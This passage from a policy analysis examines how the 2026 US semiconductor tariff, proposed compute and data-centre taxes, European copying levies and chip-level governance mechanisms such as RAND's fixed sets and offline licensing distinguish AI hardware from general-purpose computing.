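The bands fit two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which the White House named as examples when it announced the tariff. Gaming cards fall below the bands, and the chips that American companies now buy for frontier training fall above them. Even AMD's MI300X, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the MI325X, falls outside the bands because its memory is slower. So does the H200 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H200 for ordinary servers, because its TPP is about 5 per cent too low. That may be an oversight, since its memory is as fast as the standard H200's.

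The bands apply to each chip separately, so a server containing only weaker chips isn't covered, however many it holds. But if any chip in a machine falls within a band, the tariff applies to the whole machine. An importer of a server with eight H200s would pay 25 per cent of the server's full value, including its CPUs, memory and power supplies.

The third filter exempts a chip inside the bands from the tariff if the chip is for one of seven uses in the United States.

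| Exempt use | Definition or examples in the proclamation |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Facilities that need over 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data |
| Repairs and replacements | Work performed in the United States |
| Research and development | Systematic study, or the systematic use of knowledge to produce useful materials, devices, services or methods |
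| Start-ups | "Emerging growth companies", as securities law defines them |
| Consumer uses outside data centres | Gaming, personal computers, professional visualisation, workstations, cars |
| Civil industrial uses outside data centres | Factory robots, industrial machinery |
| Public sector | No definition |

The Commerce Secretary can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain.

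The exemption for data centres spares only the largest buyers, the reverse of the quantity exemptions described earlier. A supply of 100 megawatts would run about 80,000 H100s, not counting cooling, at the power draw Sastry and colleagues give for a 20,000-chip cluster. A private hospital group that imported two H200 servers to analyse scans in its own server room wouldn't qualify, and neither would a regional hosting company with 500 chips.

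Such buyers can probably use another exemption. The definition of research and development covers much ordinary technical work, and an emerging growth company can have annual revenue of up to about $1.2 billion. The consumer exemption has almost no effect now because no gaming card is in either band, but it would matter if the government widened the bands.

### How an importer claims an exemption

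U.S. Customs and Border Protection's filing guidance, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, lists nine tariff headings for these goods. Importers who owe the tariff use 9903.79.01. Those whose products have a covered customs code but fall outside both bands use 9903.79.02. The other seven headings each cover one exempt use. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, everyone who imports goods with the three customs codes must declare one of these headings. A wholesaler importing memory modules for office computers therefore has to declare that the modules aren't advanced AI chips.

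The tariff heading determines how much duty the importer owes. Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, an article by a customs broker, gives the example of a $100,000 shipment of covered chips. The importer owes either $25,000 or nothing, depending on the declared use and whether the importer can support it.

The guidance doesn't specify what evidence is enough to support an exemption claim. White & Case compare the tariff with older exemptions for farm machinery, where customs requires importers to keep and submit documents showing how they actually used the goods. The proclamation allows the Commerce Secretary to introduce end-use certificates, but doesn't require them. In the meantime, EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) advises companies to set up their own certification and record-keeping, and to keep exempt chips separate from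 others in purchasing and shipping.

A purchase contract with a data centre would be reasonable evidence of intended use at import, but not of where the chips are a year later. Neither the proclamation nor the guidance sets a minimum period of use. If a data centre operator imported H200s tariff-free, ran them for six months and then sold them abroad, it would need an export licence, but it's unclear whether anyone would owe the tariff.

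### Why the tariff falls on chips bound for China

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and before January Nvidia had no reason to bring chips for foreign customers to the United States first. The easier licence review introduced in January covers only chips exported from the United States after testing there, so an H200 for a Chinese customer has to enter the United States and leave again. Its importer pays the 25 per cent tariff because the chip has no American use to declare, while an H200 for an American buyer usually qualifies for an exemption.

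Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim most of the duty through a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff, which would otherwise have raised very little money.

White & Case and Pillsbury connect the tariff to an earlier attempt to take a share of chip sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H20. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, says Nvidia's chief executive agreed to the payment on 6 August and received the export licences two days later. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. One Wall Street firm estimated the arrangement would raise about $2 billion.

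The Constitution was a problem for the payments because it states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The companies could call the payments voluntary, but the Tax Policy Center doubts this description if they couldn't get licences without paying. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, he asked for 25 per cent. The tariff collects the same percentage when the chips enter the country, which makes it an import duty, and the Constitution allows those. Someone could still argue in court that a duty with exemptions for nearly every use except export is in substance an export tax.

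The tariff may also bring in less than a quarter of the sales revenue, because customs applies it to a product's import value, not the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia imports chips from its manufacturers and declares what it paid them, the import value could be far below the sales price.

There may also be legal ways to avoid the tariff. Pillsbury suggests that importers could use a temporary import bond, which allows goods to enter duty-free for testing if they leave again within a set time. The proclamation seems to allow this, because it preserves the special provisions that include such bonds. A foreign trade zone might also work, because companies can hold and process goods there before they formally enter the US market, which is when the tariff is due. But exporters need BIS's approval for every sale to China, and an exporter that used these routes to avoid paying might have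 more trouble getting its next application approved.

An exporter could also avoid the tariff by choosing a different chip. H100s, MI300Xs and H200 NVLs are eligible for the January licence review but fall outside the tariff's bands. The H20, which prompted the 15 per cent arrangement, is also outside the bands, so the tariff doesn't replace that arrangement for the H20.

The tariff has raised modest amounts so far. Very few H200s had reached China by July, so it can't have raised much from those sales in the first half of the year. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October. The tariff on those sales would have been $600 million if all of the products had been in the tariff's bands and had entered at their full sales price. The true figure is probably lower, because Financial Express notes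 that the sales include other chips of the same generation. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, so they may now bring in almost no revenue.

### What customs codes can't tell apart

The customs schedule has no category for AI servers at this level, so the government could not avoid the technical bands by putting a tariff on such a category. Customs codes classify products mainly by type. A processing unit under code 8471.50 may be a rack of AI accelerators, a web server or a desktop PC without its screen and keyboard. A gaming graphics card and a module with an H200 can both enter as computer parts.

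The most quoted import figure is easy to misread. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of "computer processing units" entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. The phrase resembles the customs description of 8471.50. If that is its source, the figure covers many kinds of complete machines, including ordinary servers and desktops, and isn't limited to CPUs or AI chips. It is not the value of imports that would have owed the tariff without an exemption.

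The tariff's narrow bands probably spared far more of the $143.2 billion in imports than the data-centre exemption did, though Hsiao credits the exemption. Ordinary servers don't contain a chip in either band, and B200s and B300s are above both, so servers of these kinds would avoid the tariff even without the exemption. The exemption did spare any H200 servers among the imports that were going to large American data centres.

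Other tariffs have defined exemptions by customs code alone. In April 2025 Trump exempted "semiconductors" from his new tariffs on most imports without defining the word, as Mondaq recounts. On 11 April the White House clarified the exemption by listing whole customs categories, including computers, so a laptop counted as a semiconductor product. This approach is easy to administer but exempts everything in each category. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an article in the economics newsletter Apricitas, estimated that the exemption for computers and parts covered $34 billion of imports a month, more than any other exemption, and argued that AI companies had come to rely on it completely.

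### The July review and the wider tariff

The proclamation described the January tariff as a first phase. The Commerce Secretary recommended that a second phase, after trade negotiations, impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. He also had to update the president by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so the president could decide whether to change the tariff.

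In *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, Stan (2026) reported on 27 August that the review was still unpublished and that data centre operators were relying on an exemption that might not last. The proclamation requires only an update to the president, so the secretary may have delivered it in private. The exemption appears not to have changed as of early December.

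Stan also cites a June analysis by the CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. It estimated that applying the 25 per cent rate to data centres would cost $90 billion a year, result in 243,000 fewer jobs, and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The CCIA has an obvious interest in a high estimate, and its estimate makes sense only for a tariff on nearly all servers. At 25 per cent, importers would have owed about $36 billion on the processing units imported in the first half of 2026, or $72 billion over a full year. If the government ended the data-centre exemption but kept the bands, the cost would be a small fraction of that.

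In late August, Politico reported that the administration was preparing that broader kind of tariff. According to Free Press Journal's summary of the report, *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*, the tariff could cover finished servers, laptops and games consoles. Officials were considering rates and import caps that varied by country, possibly introduced in stages. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, the January data-centre exemption might also be removed. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that on 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the plan "targeted" and said that companies producing in the United States wouldn't pay.

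The planned exemption would depend on who made the chip, and the January agreement with Taiwan shows how this could work. Pillsbury explains that a Taiwanese company building a US chip factory may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times its new capacity once the factory is complete. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that imports beyond the quota would face a duty of at most 15 per cent.

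South Korea has weaker terms. According to *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, a joint fact sheet promises Korea terms no less favourable than those in later agreements on comparable trade, but the promise may be hard to enforce. Lutnick has threatened Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with tariffs of up to 100 per cent if they don't invest in the United States. Tariffs on Korean chips could affect AI hardware because most AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, and the Korean company SK hynix had over 56 per cent of that market in early 2026.

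An exemption based on the manufacturer does not distinguish general-purpose from specialised hardware. TSMC could use its quota for gaming chips, phone chips or AI accelerators, and would probably favour its most valuable customers.

The government had still not announced the wider semiconductor rates on 26 November, according to the Taiwanese report. The day before, the administration had proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair trade practices. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* lists servers, PCs, smartphones and chips among the exempt goods, although technology from China could face an extra tariff of up to 10 per cent. Games consoles are not exempt. Comments close on 5 January, and the deadline for a final decision is 11 March. If the proposal takes effect unchanged, it could raise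 the price of an imported console but not of an AI server from the same country. US export controls, by contrast, give easier terms to gaming hardware.

### Does the tariff do its job?

The January tariff gives companies very little reason to build factories in the United States. American buyers of H200s rarely pay it, so they gain nothing by switching to a domestic supplier. Nvidia could avoid the tariff by having H200s made in America, but is unlikely to set up new production for an older chip it has stopped shipping to China.

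AI-related products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study reported by Fortune (2026). Imports of these products had grown 73 per cent since 2023, compared with 3 per cent for all other imports. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, an article by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, argues that assembly has moved from China to places such as Mexico and Taiwan but not to the United States, which still imports over 95 per cent of its servers.

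The exemptions nevertheless make sense given the administration's other aim of leading in AI. A tariff on all accelerators would have raised the cost of American data centres at once, while new chip factories take years to build. The better argument for the January tariff is that it made the threat of a larger one credible during negotiations. The White House points to hundreds of billions of dollars in promised investment. It is hard to know how much of this the threat produced, because subsidies and rapidly growing demand also gave chipmakers reasons to invest.

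The tariff does even less to help oversee AI. It can raise the price of a legally exported H200 by several thousand dollars, which slightly reduces demand but also makes smuggled chips more attractive. The Tax Policy Center raised the same concern about the 15 per cent arrangement, and warned that the government could start making policy to benefit companies whose sales revenue it shares. The government now earns money when its officials decide that a chip is not too dangerous to sell to China.

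The declarations could be useful because customs learns the intended use of every covered chip that enters the country, but the tariff covers only two models and their close equivalents. Rubin servers and office PCs both go under heading 9903.79.02, so the records can't show how much frontier hardware is arriving or who is buying it. The government could fix this without charging anyone more by creating a separate zero-rate heading for products containing a chip with a TPP above 4,800. The extra work would be small, since importers already have to check a chip's TPP and memory bandwidth to choose between the existing headings.

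## Proposed taxes on computing power, data centres and AI output

Importers pay duty on a chip once, at the border. Alberta has passed a tax on computing inside its territory, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. Each tax needs its own way to separate AI from other computing. Most use size, so they tax large data centres of every kind but not small ones.

Each proposal uses one of four tax bases. Academic and legal writers have discussed the third, but none of the US proposals compared here uses it.

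| Tax base | What officials measure | Who pays | General-purpose computing that escapes | General-purpose computing caught by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (Alberta) | Cost of computing equipment | Whoever possesses the equipment | Most sites under 75 megawatts | Web servers and storage in large sites |
| Facilities (Salinas, Wyden) | Electricity or gross receipts | The data centre or its operator | Sites up to 1 megawatt; small company IT departments | Cloud storage, university supercomputers |
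| Computation | Operations performed | The AI provider | Whatever stays under a threshold | Scientific simulation, if the law counts all operations |
| Output (Casar) | Value of tokens, or AI revenue | AI companies and some users of open models | Everything that produces no AI output | Ordinary software sold with an AI feature, possibly |

### Alberta's hardware levy

Other North American governments usually raise money from data centres through sales or property taxes on the equipment. Alberta has neither, and the Government of Alberta's *Data Centre Levy* says data centres also pay little corporate tax there. The province therefore created a levy on the hardware in the *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)*. The levy takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to the Canadian law firm BLG (2026).

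The bill, as the government introduced it, defines a data centre as a facility whose purpose is "to house and operate computing equipment for applications including data hosting and cloud computing". The listed applications also include AI, cryptocurrency mining and content delivery. Computing equipment means "tangible personal property used to process, store or transmit digital information", plus racks, cooling parts and network switches. Ordinary hard drives are therefore taxable on the same terms as AI chips such as the H100.

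The levy distinguishes between data centres only by size. It applies from 75 megawatts of electricity capacity, and a company has to add up the capacity of all its data centres in the province, including those of related companies. In a shared building, the threshold applies to the whole building, so even a firm that keeps two web servers in an 80-megawatt co-location building owes the levy on them.

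The annual amount in the bill is:

levy = (45% × cost of equipment up to three years old + 15% × cost of older equipment) × rate

The rate is 2 per cent for a site that takes all its electricity from the grid, and falls in proportion to the share the site generates itself. Grid power from new capacity built for the site counts at 1 per cent. For new equipment running entirely on ordinary grid power, the levy is 0.9 per cent of the equipment's cost in each of the first three years and 0.3 per cent a year after that, for a total of 3.3 per cent over five years.

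Before the details were settled, BLG's *Alberta confirms new AI data centre levy* warned that the levy might do little to encourage sites to generate their own power, since most large ones need a grid connection as a backup. The formula mostly addresses this by rounding the rate to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, so a site that takes less than 2.5 per cent of its electricity from the grid pays nothing.

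An operator can subtract the levy from its Alberta corporate tax and carry unused credit forward for seven years. For a profitable company, the levy is little more than an early tax payment. BLG notes that the levy is a real cost for a company without enough profit to use the credit, which would include many young AI firms. Industry executives told The Logic (2025) that this "server tax", together with limits on electricity supply, could hamper investment.

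The bill also lets officials use the tax records in their work on data-centre policy. Those records would show what a site's equipment cost, but not necessarily which chips it has.

### Three American ways to tax a facility

Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It covers any facility that "primarily contains electronic equipment used to process, store, or transmit digital information" and has a rated capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The definition doesn't mention AI. Techstrong IT reports that the tax would also apply to electricity generated on site, so a company couldn't avoid it by building its own gas plant there.

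One megawatt can power about 800 H100s or 1,700 RTX 5090s, not counting cooling, so the exemption covers roughly as much computing power as the remote-access rule lets Chinese customers rent at one site. Unlike Alberta's levy, the Salinas bill doesn't count an owner's sites together. A company could put 900 kilowatts of AI hardware in each of twenty buildings and owe nothing, while a university with a 2-megawatt supercomputer for climate research would pay.

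An electricity tax would also be higher per computation on less efficient chips. The operator of a large cluster of gaming cards would pay two to four times as much tax as the operator of an H100 cluster for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic.

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published by Senator Ron Wyden, would tax operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". It starts from almost the same definition as Salinas but exempts internet infrastructure, as well as small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. It also exempts a company's own IT department if it is small, serves the company's workforce and belongs to a business that doesn't sell AI, cloud computing or similar services.

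The staff would also exempt the share of a site's assets that dates from before 2024, except for the largest companies. If a site has $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax falls by 20 per cent. The date is a rough test for AI, because most AI hardware is newer. But a web host that replaces worn-out servers in 2027 gradually loses the exemption, even if it does no AI work.

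Another problem with taxing gross receipts is that a company that trains models in its own data centre sells nothing at that stage, so it has no receipts to tax. It could carry out a frontier training run untaxed, while a small hosting company would have to pay. The staff therefore propose a minimum for the biggest operators and customers, based on a share of the cost of the assets, annual expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit margin.

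Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* is the only one of the three with a test for AI. It would stop AI data centres from using bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. The bill defines an "AI data center" as a structure dedicated to computing equipment, including at least one graphics processing unit, "at least 20 percent of which is used for developing or operating artificial intelligence".

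The bill doesn't say whether the 20 per cent refers to floor space, electricity or computing time. The choice matters because AI racks draw much more power than ordinary ones. If each draws ten times as much, AI could fill 15 per cent of the floor and use 64 per cent of the electricity. The definition of a GPU also includes image rendering, which Google's TPUs don't do, so a hall containing only TPUs might not qualify as an AI data centre.

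Warner's proposal would also exempt any site with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A certified frontier training site would therefore keep the full deduction, while an uncertified cloud site that uses a fifth of its space for fraud detection would probably lose it.

Congress appears not to have passed any of these proposals or Casar's token tax, described below. LegiScan's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the Salinas bill went to three House committees in August. Wyden's staff promised draft legislation for the autumn. Whatever the result of the November elections, any bills still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

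### An AI site, a cloud site and an office

Suppose three sites could fall under both the Alberta levy and the Salinas tax. The AI site has 80,000 H100s and equipment worth $3 billion. The cloud site runs websites, databases and storage on equipment worth $1 billion. Both draw 100 megawatts from the grid all year. The third site is a design office with 40 RTX 5090s in workstations worth $150,000 in total. Staff use them for rendering by day and to run an open language model at night. The equipment costs are rough assumptions.

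| | Alberta levy, each of the first three years | Salinas tax, each year |
|---|---|---|
| AI site | $27 million | $8.8 million |
| Cloud site | $9 million | $8.8 million |
| Office with gaming cards | Nothing | Nothing |

The Salinas tax treats the first two sites identically because they use the same amount of electricity. Alberta's levy charges the AI site three times as much because AI hardware costs more per megawatt. Price therefore separates specialised from general-purpose hardware better than electricity does, even though Alberta's definition doesn't distinguish between the two. The office's cards draw about 23 kilowatts, far below both thresholds.

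Warner's bill would impose a one-time cost of about $70 million on the AI site, if the site is profitable. This assumes that the owner would have to deduct the equipment over the normal five-year schedule instead of immediately. It also assumes a 21 per cent tax rate and discounts later savings at 7 per cent a year. The cloud site would keep its immediate deduction if less than a fifth of the site is used for AI.

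### Taxing operations or tokens

Taxing computation seems the most direct way to tax AI. *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a "FLOP tax" that the model provider would pay on the operations used to train or run a system. Safety laws already use counts of operations as thresholds, but a tax would need an accurate count from every taxpayer's logs.

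A 2 per cent tax on the cost of computation would be about 10 cents per 10^18 operations at the rental price and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed. An RTX 5090 could perform that many 16-bit operations in 80 minutes at full speed. Metering every gaming PC to collect such small sums would not be worthwhile, so the tax would need a high threshold. It would also need a rule on bit length, as export controls have, and a way to tell AI from weather simulation, since the operations alone don't distinguish them.

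Output is easier to tie to AI. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on the value of the tokens a large AI company sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the rates start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for transactions, and rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, exceeds 5 per cent.

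Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a conservative economist, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) how anyone could identify one token when companies can divide and rearrange data at will. Casar told an interviewer, according to TaxProf Blog, that taxing the higher of the two values stops companies from gaming the definition of a token. This should work for a company that sells its tokens at market prices, because its revenue stays the same however it counts them.

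The official purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", which sounds broader than the sponsors' description. If the tax applies only to sales, a developer could train a frontier model and use it internally for a year without owing anything.

Open-weight models need a separate rule because their users may not buy tokens from anyone. Under Casar's plan, the company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The design office in the example above would probably owe nothing for extra drafts of its brochures. If the model replaced a copywriter, the office could owe tax for running the same software on the same cards, provided the tax reaches companies that small. Tax inspectors would struggle to tell these cases apart, since a company can usually give another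 reason for not filling a job.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further and would make AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million hand over half their stock. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, points out that the bill's wording would also cover Dell and Tesla.

### What Europe learned from taxing blank discs

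European countries have dealt with mixed-use hardware before. Many let people copy music and films for private use and compensate the artists through a levy on blank discs, hard drives and phones. But a company may use the same kind of drive to store invoices. These levies are part of copyright law and wouldn't bind anyone designing an AI tax, but the EU's Court of Justice has spent years on the same practical question of how to exempt buyers whose use the levy isn't meant to cover.

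In *Padawan* (2010), a Spanish shop that sold discs and MP3 players refused to pay the levy charged on all of them. The court ruled that a country can't apply the levy indiscriminately to all equipment, including equipment clearly reserved for professional uses. But it may presume that private buyers use a device's copying function, without having to prove that anyone copied a song.

Shops can't easily exempt professionals at the point of sale if they don't know who they are. In *Amazon* (2013), an Austrian case, the court accepted a levy on every sale with a refund for those who shouldn't have paid, as long as practical difficulties justify this and the refund is effective and not excessively difficult to get. In *Microsoft Mobile* (2016), it rejected Italy's system, in which exemptions depended on agreements negotiated with the collecting society and only the final user could ask for a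 refund.

*Copydan* (2015) concerned memory cards for phones, which hold many kinds of data. The court allowed a levy on such devices even if copying is a secondary function, but the importance of that function can affect the amount. A GPU levy could follow the same logic by charging more for a data-centre card than for a gaming card.

The refund model would suit consumer AI hardware badly. With AI, a government would want to spare private buyers, and there are millions of them. A 2 per cent levy on a $549 gaming card is $11, which few people would fill in a form to recover. An exemption at the point of sale makes more sense for gamers, while refunds could work for a hospital that rents space in a taxed building. Alberta avoids most of the problem by charging for equipment in large facilities rather than at the point of sale.

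Cloud services complicated the European system too. In *Strato* (2022), the court held that private copying includes copies on a cloud company's servers. But countries don't have to charge the cloud company if artists receive fair compensation in another way, such as levies on the devices people use.

### Revenue, delay and the objections

In UDN's *從另類變主流 算力課稅將成美國選戰新訴求*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek gives two reasons for a compute tax. The tax could raise money, and it could slow AI down by making it more expensive. These aims conflict, because a tax that stops people from using AI leaves less AI to tax.

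*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, focuses on the case for revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. Of the survey's 34 options, ten are taxes on data centres and only two are taxes on chips. Those two are a computer equipment tax, the type Alberta chose, which data-centre operators would pay, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which importers or exporters would pay. The list doesn't include a tax on operations. Ramzanali doesn't recommend a particular option in the survey, but he did endorse Casar's bill.

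Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution argue that a tax specifically on AI would do far less than its supporters hope, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. They would rather change how the US taxes capital in general. The revenue estimates support their argument. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, about a thousandth of the $1.8 trillion the government expects from payroll taxes in 2026. That could pay for some parks and housing but couldn't replace taxes on wages.

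The proposed rates wouldn't slow AI much either. The Salinas tax comes to about $110 a year for each H100, or 0.2 per cent of a year's rent for the chip at the price used earlier. Even a tax that doubled the cost of computing might cause only a short delay. A developer with a fixed budget would have to halve its computation, which would put it about five months behind if frontier training runs grow fivefold each year.

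The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that higher costs would slow productivity growth and discourage small firms in particular. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* mentions drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection as uses that would suffer. This is hard to believe of a 0.2 per cent tax, but the objection would be strong against a tax high enough to slow AI. Exempting small data centres wouldn't fully protect small users, because a biotech start-up that rents from a large cloud company would still pay the tax through its bill.

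Cato Institute (2026) argues that a tax on inputs builds up as companies pass it on. For example, a bank that pays more for computing passes the cost on to a shop, which passes it on to customers, so the final burden depends on how many companies handled the product. According to the Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish taxes on equipment from taxes on the final users of AI. A tax on final users avoids the build-up but does not cover computing power that a developer uses for itself.

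ITIF also expects companies to move abroad. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, which favours low and neutral taxes, has the same worry about the Wyden and Warner plans because they don't cover foreign data centres. The risk grows with the tax rate. One cent per kilowatt-hour would add noticeably to a power bill but little to the total cost of an AI site, where chips are the main expense. ITIF names Brazil as a growing destination, but the November rule makes it harder for non-American companies to get advanced chips there. A tax on sales to American customers, wherever the servers are, would reduce the incentive to move. Wyden's staff say the question needs more work.

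ITIF also objects that the tax base isn't shrinking and that mass unemployment is extraordinarily unlikely. It calculates that tax revenue would decline only if labour's share of national income fell by five percentage points in a single year. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) cites estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over 10 to 15 years. That is too slow to meet ITIF's condition, but the government could still collect much less than it otherwise would have. RAND nevertheless prefers broad tax reform to taxes on particular technologies.

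Casar's sliding rate is a partial answer, because the tax stays low if the job losses never come. It also fits the finding in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) that any fixed policy is fragile when nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or help them. But the unemployment rate doesn't show why people lost their jobs, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax on AI companies just as their customers were cutting back.

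The Tax Foundation would rather tax profits when they arrive and treat all investment alike. It objects that under Warner's bill, a company could deduct a server at once if it stood in a factory but only over several years if it stood in an AI data centre. This criticism is fair, and it applies to any rule that depends on where hardware is or what it does. But under a tax on profits, a developer can build and use very large clusters for years without paying the tax while it reports losses. Alberta compromises by collecting its levy early and giving the money back through the tax credit. This makes the levy easier on profitable companies, but it also means the levy does almost nothing to slow them down.

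## Technical limits on chips as a condition of exemption

In the October 2023 rule that created Note 2 and License Exception NAC, BIS also invited the public to propose, by 18 December 2023, technical solutions that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of listed chips to train advanced AI models. This would allow a different kind of exemption, since a chip with such a limit could be exempt however high its TPP. A film studio could run eight of these chips at full speed, but nobody could combine ten thousand of them into a cluster for training frontier models.

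### The two RAND designs

In January 2024, RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), which describes two designs for technical limits on chips. A "fixed set" limits which chips can exchange data at high speed. "Offline licensing" makes a chip unusable without a valid licence, which the chip itself checks.

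In a fixed set, each chip holds a secret key and a list of the other members. Before opening a fast link, it sends the other chip a random number to sign with its own key. If the signature belongs to a member, the link runs at full speed, and otherwise it stays slow. This requires keys that an owner can't copy, and link circuits that enforce the limit even if the owner replaces the software.

The fixed set would barely affect small users. It would burden people who run large clusters for lawful purposes, such as climate researchers, and anyone whose chips change. If one chip in a set of eight fails, someone with the right authority has to admit its replacement to the set. A second-hand chip would be much less useful without the rest of its set.

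Deciding how slow the outside link must be is harder than it was in 2024. A fixed set of eight would put its owner in much the same position as a participant in Covenant-72B, with fast links among eight chips and a slow connection to everyone else. Epoch AI's trend suggests that splitting a training run over 10,000 groups takes six times as many operations. If so, 80,000 H100s in sets of eight could do the work of about 13,000 in a normal cluster, enough for a GPT-4-scale run in about six weeks. Fixed sets would therefore greatly hinder a large developer but might not stop it from doing such a run.

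A regulator could set the limit below the speed of a home internet connection, but only for data from other AI chips. If the limit covered everything entering the chip, filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory at 60 megabits per second would take three hours. Data from other AI chips is hard to single out because it can also arrive through the host computer. This is especially hard on gaming cards, which have no separate link to other chips and receive game scenery over the same PCIe connection that would carry training updates.

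Offline licensing avoids the problem of link speed. The chip keeps a protected count of how much it has run. A licence is a small file, signed by the chipmaker or a regulator, that identifies the chip and allows it a certain amount of use. The chip checks the signature, runs until it has used up the allowance, and then needs a new file. The owner can bring the file on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. A smuggled chip would stop working when its last licence ran out, and the regulator could refuse renewal to an owner who had collected too many chips.

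This design burdens every owner, including a university with one server, because each has to keep renewing its licence. Someone also has to issue licences for as long as the chips are in use, which may be longer than the chipmaker wants to support them.

Kulp and colleagues present the mechanisms as proposals that need more research and would supplement export controls. Security was the main thing still unproven. The owner has physical possession of the chip, can spend months examining it, and may have help from a government's laboratories.

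### From proposals to working parts

In April 2024, James Petrie proposed a simpler version of offline licensing that chipmakers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The chip must accept only firmware its maker has signed, refuse to return to an older version, and store a few numbers safely. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 probably had all three features. The design remains vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

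*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which builds on the RAND work, also focuses on functions that manufacturers would build securely into AI hardware. But no manufacturer appears to sell a chip with a fixed set or an offline licence for export-control purposes, and BIS doesn't seem to have offered an exemption for one. Without a promised exemption, a chipmaker has little reason to pay for the engineering and then explain to customers why their chips might stop working.

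Engineers have tested one component, proof of identity, on real AI chips. Data-centre GPUs can already sign messages to show which chip sent them. Both RAND designs need this ability, and so does location verification, discussed below.

### Limits that already separate product lines

Chipmakers routinely limit chips for commercial reasons, selling one design at several prices by giving the cheaper products less memory, no fast interconnect or slower AI arithmetic. Two pairs of Nvidia products show how large these differences can be. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications. The arithmetic column gives speeds for 16-bit numbers with a 32-bit running total, a common choice for training because it keeps rounding errors small.

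| Product | Market | Memory | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Games | 24 GB | 165 | 5,285 |
| L40S | Data centres | 48 GB | 362 | 5,864 |
| RTX 5090 | Games | 32 GB | 210 | 6,704 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | Engineering, film | 96 GB | About 500 | About 8,000 |

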